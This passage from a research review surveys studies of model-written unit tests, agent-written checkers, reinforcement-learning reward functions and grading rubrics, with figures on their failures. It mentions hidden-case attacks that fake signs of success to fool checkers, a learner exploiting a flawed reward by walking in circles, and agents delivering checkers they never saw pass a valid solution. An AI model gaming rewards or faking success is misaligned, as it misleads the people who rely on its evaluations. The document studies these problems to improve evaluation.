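Taherkhani and colleagues also cite an older study for the claim that 34–62% of generated tests are often invalid. This range is close to their own, 30–65%, but refers to a different problem. The cited study, *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024), compared five open models and GPT-4 with EvoSuite, a conventional test generator. All the models did worse than EvoSuite, mainly because hallucination made so many of their tests invalid. Those tests are syntactically invalid, so they fail as code before any output can be compared with the expected one. The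 34–62% range therefore doesn't estimate how often models get the expected output wrong, and it describes models from 2024 or earlier.

### Tests that miss bugs

Other studies find that generated tests are too weak. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming-contest problems, with an average of 37 incorrect human submissions per problem. Models including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B wrote 50 tests for each problem, with expected outputs. Few of the tests agreed with a known correct solution.

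The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every known wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. The second measure is very strict, because missing one submission out of 37 counts as failing the whole problem. A method that also showed the model correct and incorrect human solutions caught 91% of the wrong programs, but it still missed at least one on about two-thirds of the problems. These results are dated, and newer models may choose better test inputs.

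Developers can avoid miscalculated outputs by having a model write only the test inputs, then running a correct program on them to get the expected outputs. LiveCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, works this way. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own extensive test suites. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

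Adding more inputs of the same kind gives diminishing returns, because similar tests tend to catch the same bugs. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes the bug in a wrong program, and ρ the average correlation between the tests' results. Ma and colleagues treat n correlated tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The chance of catching the wrong program is then at most about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so this bound approaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

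For example, if p and ρ are both 0.2, ten tests are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones and have a 55% chance of catching the bug, compared with 89% for ten fully independent tests. A hundred tests raise the chance only to 66%, and no number of tests can raise it above 67%. The formula is approximate and assumes that p and ρ stay the same as the suite grows, but detection rates in the experiments levelled off similarly. In the word-counting example, a thousand sentences with single spaces would be no more likely to catch the bug than one.

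*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fault that random inputs hide. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks up the tree separately from each node gets the right answer and finishes quickly on random trees, which are usually shallow. It can be far too slow on a large tree that forms one long chain. A test suite needs such a tree to catch the fault, and random generation is very unlikely to produce one.

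Their method has a model write programs that generate inputs, including inputs designed to defeat particular wrong or slow solutions, and takes the expected outputs from solutions written by people. On programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the resulting tests had precision and recall about 11 percentage points higher on average than existing synthetic tests, and precision rose by up to 40 points on harder problems. The higher recall means the new tests also rejected fewer correct programs. He and colleagues found that inputs from model-written generators were more likely to be valid than inputs the model wrote directly, which resembles the advantage of rules over lists in the previous section.

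People also write weak tests. He and colleagues report that APPS, an older benchmark, uses hand-written tests, and that 60% of the programs that pass them are wrong. This figure shows how hard it is to write good tests for contest problems, but it doesn't measure how models compare with people.

In more recent work, Taherkhani and colleagues also ran their tests on mutants, which are copies of the reference implementation with small deliberate changes. Suites written in a single step caught 44% to 70% of the mutants. No suite can catch them all, because some behave exactly like the original, but these suites also missed many that behave differently.

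A model whose tests are usually valid does not necessarily write stronger tests. On BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 mini had a validity rate of 61% and caught 50% of the mutants, while Gemma 12B had a rate of 35% and caught 64%. Invalid tests can inflate the share of mutants caught, but Gemma 12B still caught more after the researchers filtered out most of the invalid tests.

### Shared blind spots

A test writer may also overlook the same cases as the model whose programs it grades. If a model takes "word" to mean anything between two single spaces, it will probably write both the faulty word-counting program and a test that accepts it. Ma and colleagues found that models' programs easily passed tests written by the same models. On contest problems with published official tests, the programs did much better on the model-written tests than on the official ones. That difference doesn't prove that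 the programs and tests miss the same cases, because easier tests would have the same effect.

Comparing bugs written by models and by people gives better evidence. Test suites that researchers built mainly from model-generated data missed people's bugs far more often than models' bugs. The models' errors were also more alike than people's, which varied widely.

Models wrote all the programs that LeetCode rejected, so the LiveCodeBench tests had missed bugs of the kind they are supposed to catch. Bugs typical of people may also matter in suites used only to grade models, because training can change the mistakes a model makes, and a suite that covers only the old mistakes may miss the new ones.

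These studies seem to contradict the high catch rates that Chen and colleagues report. One reason for the difference is that Ma and colleagues checked expected outputs against correct solutions, so a wrong program failed only if an input exposed its bug. Many of the test suites in Chen and colleagues' study rejected wrong programs by accident, as in the word-counting example.

But accidental rejections are only part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 14B model's wrong expected values with the reference's outputs, the suites that then accepted the reference still caught 95% of the wrong programs. The programs also differ. HumanEval+ contains short functions, and two Qwen models wrote all the wrong solutions in its pool. The contest problems have more constraints and edge cases, and people wrote the wrong submissions. The inputs models choose seem good enough for simple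 functions but too weak for hard problems.

### Tests written from code

The models in these experiments wrote their tests from descriptions, but developers also ask models to test existing programs. A model that sees the code has less need to guess what a function does with unusual input, so it should invent fewer requirements. But it may treat the code's behaviour as correct even when the code is faulty. For example, the faulty word-counting program returns 3 when "red" and "blue" have two spaces between them. A model that reads the program may work out this result and write 3 as the expected output, producing a test that accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one.

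Taherkhani and colleagues call this a "circularity of error" and recommend writing tests from the description instead. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) studies the same problem using Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java programs, and proposes a method that generates tests from a specification. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues (2024), generated assertions also tended to capture what a program did rather than what it should have done.

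Copying a program's current behaviour into its tests is harmless when the code is known to be correct, and useful when a developer only wants to know whether a later change alters what the program does. It is dangerous when the tests are meant to check whether the program is correct. Writing tests from the description avoids this danger, but the model must then work out the expected behaviour itself, and the results of Chen and colleagues and Taherkhani and colleagues show that it often gets this wrong.

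He et al. reduce both risks by taking expected outputs from several independent programs. They run up to eight human-written solutions on each problem's inputs and require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. A bug in one solution is unlikely to reach the tests unless another solution shares it. This works for contest problems because most of them already have several published solutions, but new tasks rarely do.

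A test with a correct expected output can still reject correct programs if the problem has several right answers, like the Sudoku puzzles in the first section. In the problems that He and colleagues collected, 25.4% need a more flexible check than direct comparison with one stored answer, for example because the members of a set can come in any order. For these, a model writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent, and that function can also be wrong.

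## Can agents write checkers and reward functions for longer tasks?

A test suite can grade a short function by its return values alone. An AI agent that changes a customer's order or repairs a large program takes many steps, and a checker may have to examine those steps, the final state of the database, or the behaviour of the whole program. Developers can ask another agent to write the checker. Unlike a model that writes a test suite in one pass, an agent can explore the environment, run commands and try out a draft before finishing the checker.

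### Checking the checkers

Yin and colleagues measured how well this works on 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them, the solver has to call the right software functions with the right arguments. In another 80, it works in a simulated setting such as a shop or a bank, and the result depends on its actions and the state they produce. In the other 47, it has to repair a real Python project.

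The agent that writes the checker gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task. It doesn't see a reference solution or any of the attempts its checker will grade. It has 90 minutes for each task, and it can write its own trial solutions to test whether a draft checker passes the good ones and fails the bad ones.

Yin and colleagues then ran every finished checker on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. The 1,566 valid cases consist of one reference solution per task, 840 variants with cosmetic changes such as different formatting, and 504 variants that reach the goal in a different way. Most of the 3,427 invalid cases contain ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, but 798 are attacks designed to fool the checker, for example by faking a sign of success. The labels depend on the original benchmarks' graders, so they audited those graders first and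 dropped 45 tasks with defects.

The score combines two percentages:

score = acceptance rate of valid cases + rejection rate of invalid cases − 100

Each task counts equally in both rates. A perfect checker scores 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. One that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does one that rejects everything. A checker that crashes on every case gets no credit for either rate and scores −100.

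Nineteen models wrote checkers in the same harness, the software that manages an agent's model calls and tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of valid cases and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 54.0 and Kimi K3 at 53.4. Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, a small model from ByteDance, scored lowest, at 10.6.

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid cases than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid cases and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Crashes and timeouts explain some of the low acceptance, but every model's checkers explicitly rejected most of the valid cases they failed to accept. As with the test suites in the previous section, a high rejection rate is a poor guide to quality. Checkers by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rejected 95.4% of invalid cases, slightly more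 than GPT-6 Astra's did, but accepted only 27.4% of valid ones.

The gap between the two rates depends heavily on the type of task. The averages over the 19 models were:

| Task type | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Simulated settings | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code repairs | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

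Function-call tasks are the closest to an answer key, because the instruction largely determines which calls are correct. Leniency was a bigger problem on these tasks. Eight of the 19 models wrote checkers that accepted valid cases more reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers accepted 31% of the attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's accepted 17%.

In the simulated settings, every model's checkers accepted less than half of the valid cases, and GPT-6 Astra's accepted 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers let no attacks through but accepted only 23% of valid cases. Acceptance varied most for code repairs, from 79.5% for Kimi K3 to 0% for GPT-5.1. The three types come from different benchmarks, so other differences between the benchmarks may contribute to these gaps.

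The harness also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result in the study, when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent tool. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. A separate comparison found that more reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's total score. The researchers generated only one set of checkers for each combination of model and harness and ran no significance tests, so small differences in rank mean little.

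Zhang and colleagues also found that the harness had a large effect. They had one model, GLM-5.2, write checkers in seven general-purpose harnesses, and measured agreement with the official graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. On tasks with more demanding software environments, the main problem was that agents often failed to deliver a checker. The checkers they did deliver erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, as in the study by Yin and colleagues. The two studies share several researchers, so they aren't fully independent.

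### Checkers that reject everything

When the acceptance rate is 67%, roughly two-thirds of the checkers accept every valid solution to their task and the rest accept none, rather than each checker rejecting about a third. In the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had case-by-case records, between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case of their task, valid and invalid alike.

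A checker that rejects everything has an acceptance rate of 0 and a rejection rate of 100, so it adds nothing to the model's score. But it raises the model's average rejection rate, which makes the model's checkers look more discriminating than they are.

In one of the four conditions of an additional run of GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 checkers, about a third, rejected everything. Overall, the checkers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. Excluding those 75, the rates work out to about 97% and 92% for the other 147, whose more common error was accepting invalid solutions.

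This pattern is partly due to how the researchers built the hidden cases. More than half of the valid cases are cosmetic variants of a reference solution, so a check that rejects the reference will usually reject its variants too. But this doesn't explain why the checkers reject the reference itself. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted only 69% of the reference solutions and 57% of the solutions that took another route, so unusual approaches explain only part of the problem.

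Testing against a single valid solution would therefore identify almost every checker of this kind, but the agent doesn't have a valid solution when it writes the checker unless it solves the task itself.

### How the faults survive self-testing

To find out why agents didn't notice these faults, Yin and colleagues read the code and working records behind 16 faulty checkers by GPT-6 Astra, covering 12 tasks. They chose checkers that would help explain failures they had already seen, so the 16 cases show how checkers go wrong but not how often each fault occurs. They also identified the faults by reading the code, without removing the suspect check and rerunning the checker.

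One of the 16 is the bank checker from the first section. The agent being graded had to submit a card application for a customer and record a reason for closure. GPT-6 Astra added a list of permitted operations (an allowlist) to the checker to catch unrelated changes to the bank's records, but left out the dispute query, even though the task's public list of tools includes it.

All nine valid solutions in the hidden set use the query. The checker treated it as an unsupported "mutation" (a change to the data) and rejected all nine without running any of them in the simulated bank.

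The agent had tried the checker on a solution that it expected to pass. That solution didn't use the dispute query, so the test could not have revealed the omission. The checker also returned a failure, because the agent had already used its 20 allowed runs in the environment and the checker could not replay the solution's actions. In its final message, the agent acknowledged that it had not finished testing, but it delivered the checker anyway.

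For eight of the 16 checkers, including this one, no self-test showed a complete valid solution passing. Another example is the checker for a shop task in which the customer wants to remove three office items from an order. It recognised office items by keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. The exhausted allowance did not cause these rejections directly, because finished checkers get a fresh allowance for grading, but it did mean that the agents delivered checkers they had never seen accept a complete valid solution.

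The other eight checkers passed their self-tests, but those tests used only solutions that the faulty check already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". In one task, the solver had to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The checker rejected any patch that changed an `__init__.py` file or either of two kinds of file that can interfere with test runs. But Django keeps ordinary code in some of its `__init__.py` files, and all four valid patches in the hidden set edit one of them.

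The agent's own trial patch edited a different file, `query.py`. The agent fixed several technical problems until the checker passed this patch and failed a wrong one and an empty one, but the ban on `__init__.py` remained. Testing more patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the ban. Testing more wrong patches would not have exposed it either, because a checker that rejects a wrong patch for a bad reason can still appear to work.

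The ban also wasn't needed to catch the bad patches in the hidden set. In another run, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for the same task that protected the test files and then ran the patched code to check its behavior. This checker accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones.

A checker can pass its own tests and still reject valid solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two checkers for a task that involved cancelling five restaurant bookings. Each checker received the solver's function calls as both raw text and structured data. The checker written in Codex required the raw text to be valid JSON, although the task did not. Its self-tests passed because they supplied only the structured data, but it then rejected all seven valid solutions. The checker written in the common harness used only the structured data and accepted all seven, even though its self-test never ran because a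 system command was missing. Both checkers rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

Zhang and colleagues give a general reason for these difficulties. A coding agent normally finds its mistakes by running tests, but the natural tests for a checker are the attempts it will grade, which don't exist yet. The checker also runs later than the agent that wrote it, and may have access to different evidence. An agent can inspect a file or query a database while writing the checker, then wrongly assume the checker can do the same.

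Solving the task first can help with both problems. In one shop task, Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code carried out the correct exchange of a customer's earbuds and saved the resulting database state for comparison. Its checker accepted all nine valid solutions. In the common harness, the same model wrote a checker that relied on replaying an exchange the model had never managed to run, and that checker accepted none. The saved state may not explain the difference, because the two harnesses also differ in other ways.

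### Writing a reward for every step

A checker evaluates an attempt after it is over. That may be too late for a reinforcement learning agent that starts out acting almost at random. In DoorKey, a task in a simple grid world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the only reward comes at the goal, the agent may never receive it and so have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, and language models can write the code that calculates them.

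In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong with reward code written by language models, building on two systems from 2024. Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated control tasks, tested hundreds of candidates in parallel, and developed new ones from the best. Text2Reward generated reward code from a description of the task and a compact representation of its environment. Both systems produced impressive results, but Wang and colleagues say they gave little insight into why particular reward functions failed.

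Their own method uses far fewer attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a description of the task and writes a Python function that returns a reward after each step. The software runs the function on dummy inputs to catch crashes, then uses it to train a learner for 500 episodes, or attempts at the task. If the learner succeeds less than 95% of the time, Haiku gets its code back with the success rate, average reward and a diagnosis of likely faults, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, a fresh learner trains with the final function for 3,000 episodes.

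In one run on DoorKey, the first draft of the reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step holding the key. Carrying the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much reward as opening the door. The trial learner succeeded 29% of the time with this draft, and 67% and 78% with the next two versions. The final version removed the reward for holding the key and added a penalty for getting stuck, and the learner reached 99% after the longer training.

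Over ten runs per task, the average success rates on four of the grid-world tasks were:

| Task | No added rewards | One draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped greatly on the two tasks with a clear sequence of subgoals, such as getting a key and opening a door. On LavaGap and FourRooms, learners did better on average without them.

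With one-shot reward functions, success on DoorKey varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained five learners with each of five reward functions. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of function, with a confidence interval of 66% to 100%. One-shot reward functions for this task, like one-shot test suites, tend to be either good or nearly useless.

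### What goes wrong in reward code

The most damaging fault was "reward flooding", in which small rewards for routine actions outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey function gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. The learner collected these rewards by walking in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

A classical form of reward shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising the state is, and pays the change in potential when the agent moves from s to s′:

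F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted payments over an episode of T steps are added up, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, leaving

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The total added reward depends on where the agent starts, where it ends and how long it takes, but not on its route. If γ is 1, a path that returns to its starting point adds zero reward. Adding rewards of this form also leaves the best strategy for the original task unchanged. The model-written functions did not follow this form, so they don't have this guarantee.

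The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment's software interface. In this grid world, action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but some functions treated the numbers as compass directions. Others tried to read information that the environment doesn't supply. More rarely, the added rewards seemed too small to influence the learner. *MLREF* (2026) lists similar faults in reward code that models write directly: hallucination, syntax errors and a poor match with the task's aim. It proposes revising the parts of a reward function separately instead of rewriting the whole.

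Better instructions can prevent many of these errors. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues gave three models a complete description of the interface and a checklist of common faults before they wrote a first draft. None of the functions misused the interface. First drafts led to 99.5% success on DoorKey for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91.1% for Claude Opus 5. Revision still raised Claude Opus 5's average on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%, but none of the six differences between first and revised drafts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the improvement in the table above probably came from the advice in the revision prompt rather than from feedback on the particular function.

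These faults differ from the false rejections in the study by Yin and colleagues. A checker accepts or rejects each attempt, whereas a shaping function assigns a number to every step and so gives some attempts more reward than others. Under the DoorKey function that rewarded steps forward, a learner that reached the goal still received the environment's own reward, but it could also collect plenty of reward without going there. This is closer to false acceptance, although the function never marks anything as correct.

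The grid world also records whether the learner has reached the goal, independently of the reward, so high reward with low success may mean that the reward function is faulty. A developer who relies on a model-written checker has no second measure of success. If the checker rejects every attempt, the developer cannot tell from the results whether the checker is faulty or the task is too hard for the solver.

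Even with an independent measure, the diagnosis can be wrong. The software warned the language model about flooding whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no success criterion. The software recorded their success rate as zero, and their average rewards were around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of its reward functions.

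Trial training can't be run safely on patients. In intensive care, a rule that gives a reward of 1 whenever a patient's mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 encourages a learner to raise the pressure directly with drugs, whether or not the patient is recovering. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) give this example in *MEDR* and instead have a language model write a function based on changes in a broader health score. The function gives less weight to old measurements and subtracts a penalty for aggressive treatment.

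The model writes several candidate reward functions, and the method chooses among them using past patient records. It favours functions whose rewards rise with survival and stable organ function, fall when measurements are out of date, and rise when patients improve with little treatment. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained with the chosen functions scored 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians' own policies on three treatment tasks. Those scores are estimates from past records and are least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom gave, where a fault in the reward function would also be hardest to detect.

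## Do model-written rubrics contain the criteria that matter?

Developers use rubrics for answers that test suites and checker programs can't grade, such as explanations and advice. A model that writes a rubric has to work out what a good answer requires, including things the user never mentions.

### From a prompt to a score

Developers usually generate a rubric by giving a model the task and asking for a checklist. With one prompt in *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ask a model to break the instruction into explicit requirements, implied requirements, matters of style and things to avoid, and then to write a checkable item for each. In the prompt's worked example, the task is to list five benefits of hydration without naming any brand of water, and the checklist items include whether the response has exactly five points and whether it avoids brand names.

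A model judge then reads a response and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Let v_k be 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. Then

score = Σ w_k v_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Negative weights penalize things a response should not do, and the denominator omits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every weight is 1, so the score is the share of criteria met. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

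Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents. The explanation should avoid jargon, though the user doesn't say so. Suppose a model writes three criteria for this request: the answer describes a shared record of transactions (weight 3), explains why nobody can secretly alter it (weight 3), and names one use (weight 1). Answer A meets all three but uses language few grandparents would follow. It scores 7/7, or 1. Answer B is clear but names no use, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86, and ranks below A even though it is the better answer.

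Adding a fourth criterion, "avoids unexplained technical terms", with a weight of 5 would reverse the result. Answer A would score 7/12 (0.58) and answer B 11/12 (0.92). If the model labelled the new criterion minor, with a weight of 1, the two answers would tie at 0.875. A rubric can therefore include the right criterion but give it too little weight to favour the better answer.

### Judges with and without human rubrics

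RubricBench tests how often this happens. It has 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human verdict on which is better. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing datasets covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, and kept only difficult ones. In many pairs the worse response looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.

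Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task. They saw only the instruction, so they could not tailor the criteria to the better response. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept the criteria on which they agreed. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Model judges chose the better response under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The percentages of correct choices were:

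| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

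The 27% gap that Zhang and colleagues report is a difference of 27 percentage points. In relative terms, DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy rises by 47% when it uses human rubrics instead of its own. The average gap across the seven judges is 26.4 points.

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the pairs were chosen so that the worse response looks better. For the five judges already above chance, writing a rubric first added only 1.6 to 4.4 points.

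With human rubrics, the judges still chose wrongly in roughly 15% to 27% of pairs, partly because they misapplied sound criteria. But poor judging can't explain the gap between human and model-written rubrics, because the gap remained when two people judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with the Gemini ones.

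The size of the gap depends on which pairs are used. On nine less heavily filtered sets of response pairs, Yang and colleagues found that rubrics written in a single call identified the better response 70% of the time. Their models differed from those tested on RubricBench, so the comparison is rough, but model-written rubrics probably do better on ordinary pairs than on RubricBench.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

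A model-written rubric can favour the worse response. In one RubricBench task, the user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to point out the missing information and ask for it. The model's rubric checks whether the calculation is accurate, so it favours a response that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks for the rate.

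In the other task, the user wants Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into the format of MongoDB, a different kind of database. This is unrealistic, and the human rubric requires the response to say so and define which queries the code supports. The model's rubric omits this requirement and instead requires particular software libraries and a particular design pattern. Under the model's rubric, a response that honestly states its limits is rejected as incomplete.

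The gap is widest on safety, which makes up 7% of the pairs. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. The right response in these tasks is often a refusal, but a model writing a rubric for a harmful request tends to list criteria for carrying it out, and a refusal fails nearly all of them.

### Counting missing and unmatched criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion. For five methods of generating rubrics, they measured recall, the share of human criteria that the generated rubric included, and the share of generated criteria that matched no human criterion:

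| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the human criteria, even though it starts from broad criteria that people have written. Longer rubrics generally had higher recall, but most of their extra criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. About 11 of the 15 criteria in an average OpenRubric rubric had no match, compared with about two of the four in an average RocketEval rubric.

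The paper calls the last column the "hallucination rate", which makes the unmatched criteria sound worse than they are. The annotators deliberately wrote short lists of essential requirements. If a 15-item rubric contained all five criteria from a human list and ten other valid ones, 67% of its items would have no match.

The strict matching rule also lowers recall. A generated criterion counts as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the human one. A slightly broader version therefore counts as unmatched, even though it may still catch the flaw that the human criterion was meant to catch. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, applied the rule, and people agreed with its decisions on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

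A separate analysis gives a better estimate of how many criteria are bad. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to its task, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of 732 model-written criteria and 10.1% of 574 human-written ones. Invented requirements are evidently more common in model-written rubrics, but far less common than the 70% figures suggest. Model-written rubrics also had a higher share of criteria that were strict but unnecessary (13.7%, compared with 8.4% for human-written rubrics).

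### Borrowing from rubrics for similar questions

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether a model writes better rubrics when its prompt includes human rubrics for similar questions. Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics, mainly for medical questions from HealthBench. A human criterion counted as missed if no generated criterion reached a chosen similarity to it on a scale from 0 to 1.

At a threshold of 0.2, the model missed 56.4% of the human criteria when given no examples and 41.2% when given examples. The share of generated criteria that matched no human criterion also fell with examples, from 55.7% to 41.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, so the improvement is more informative than the absolute figures. At 0.1, only 8.7% of the criteria generated without examples and 3.1% of those generated with them were unmatched.

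The examples also made the generated criteria more repetitive. At the 0.2 threshold, the share of criterion pairs that were too similar rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. A typical case is a rubric that awards points for advising a transfer to hospital and deducts points for failing to advise it, which counts the same advice twice.

That case comes from a question asked by a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' rubric has criteria for handling specific emergencies, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby and massaging the uterus after heavy bleeding. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples covers urgent transfer and warning signs but neither of these measures.

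A more basic fault is that five of the rubric's ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points. For example, a response loses 4 points for not downplaying the urgency of complications. The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so if the judge applies them literally, a response that meets all ten criteria scores 0, the same as one that meets none.

Errors like this may help explain why human-written answers scored an average of −0.035 under the rubrics written without examples and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Checking for missing criteria would not detect these errors, because the text of each criterion is sensible.

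Dhole and Agichtein also compared answers' scores under generated and physician-written rubrics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, was 0.426 without examples and 0.545 with them. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics brought its wording closer to theirs, but the correlation was only 0.457, so similar wording does not guarantee similar scores.

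### Are the criteria never written, or written and left out?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the gap arises because models can apply a good rubric but often fail to work out which unstated requirements matter. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) argues that models often do write the necessary criteria, and that the difficulty is picking them out of a long list.

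The study covered due diligence, the checks a company makes before a business deal. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. One criterion is that the executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents for criteria, first by proposing them freely in four separate runs, then by going through the contractual provisions, following names from one document to another, and checking whether an answer would have to mention particular facts. A final process added missing details such as dates and amounts. After duplicates were removed, each task had 336 to 478 candidate criteria, which covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average.

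A rubric of 400 criteria is impractical, so the method ranks candidates by their average similarity to the five most similar candidates in the pool and keeps the top ones. This assumes that a requirement the model generates repeatedly is likely to matter. The top 60 candidates covered only 34.9% of the expert criteria.

Karkehabadi and colleagues then made a second selection from the same pool, this time using the expert rubric. At each step they took the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria. Sixty candidates chosen this way covered 87.6% of the expert criteria, as much as the whole pool. They call the difference of 52.7 percentage points between the two selections the "coverage-selection gap".

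The second selection proves that the pool contained 60 suitable criteria, but not that anyone could find them without the expert rubric, which a developer lacks. The first selection is also a weak baseline, because if the pool contains ten versions of one requirement, all ten are close to each other, so they rank highly and displace other requirements. Two alternatives in which a language model pruned the pool did no better, and reduced F1 by about 0.10 compared with keeping every candidate.

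When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric in one call from the same documents, it covered 78.2% of the expert criteria on average, far more than the top 60 candidates from the pool. This casts more doubt on the idea that selection is the main obstacle, since much of the selection problem seems to come from generating hundreds of candidates. However, the comparison depends on the length of the single-call rubrics, because a very long one would need pruning too.

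The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Karkehabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,147 varied instructions | 4 reviews of business documents |
| Human criteria per task | Mostly 4–6 | 58–73 |
| Condition for a match | Accepts and rejects essentially the same responses | States the same requirement |
| Model that decided matches | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a human check of 200 criteria | GPT-5.6 Sol, which also wrote the criteria, with no human check |
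| Main result | How often a judge picks the better response | Share of expert criteria covered |

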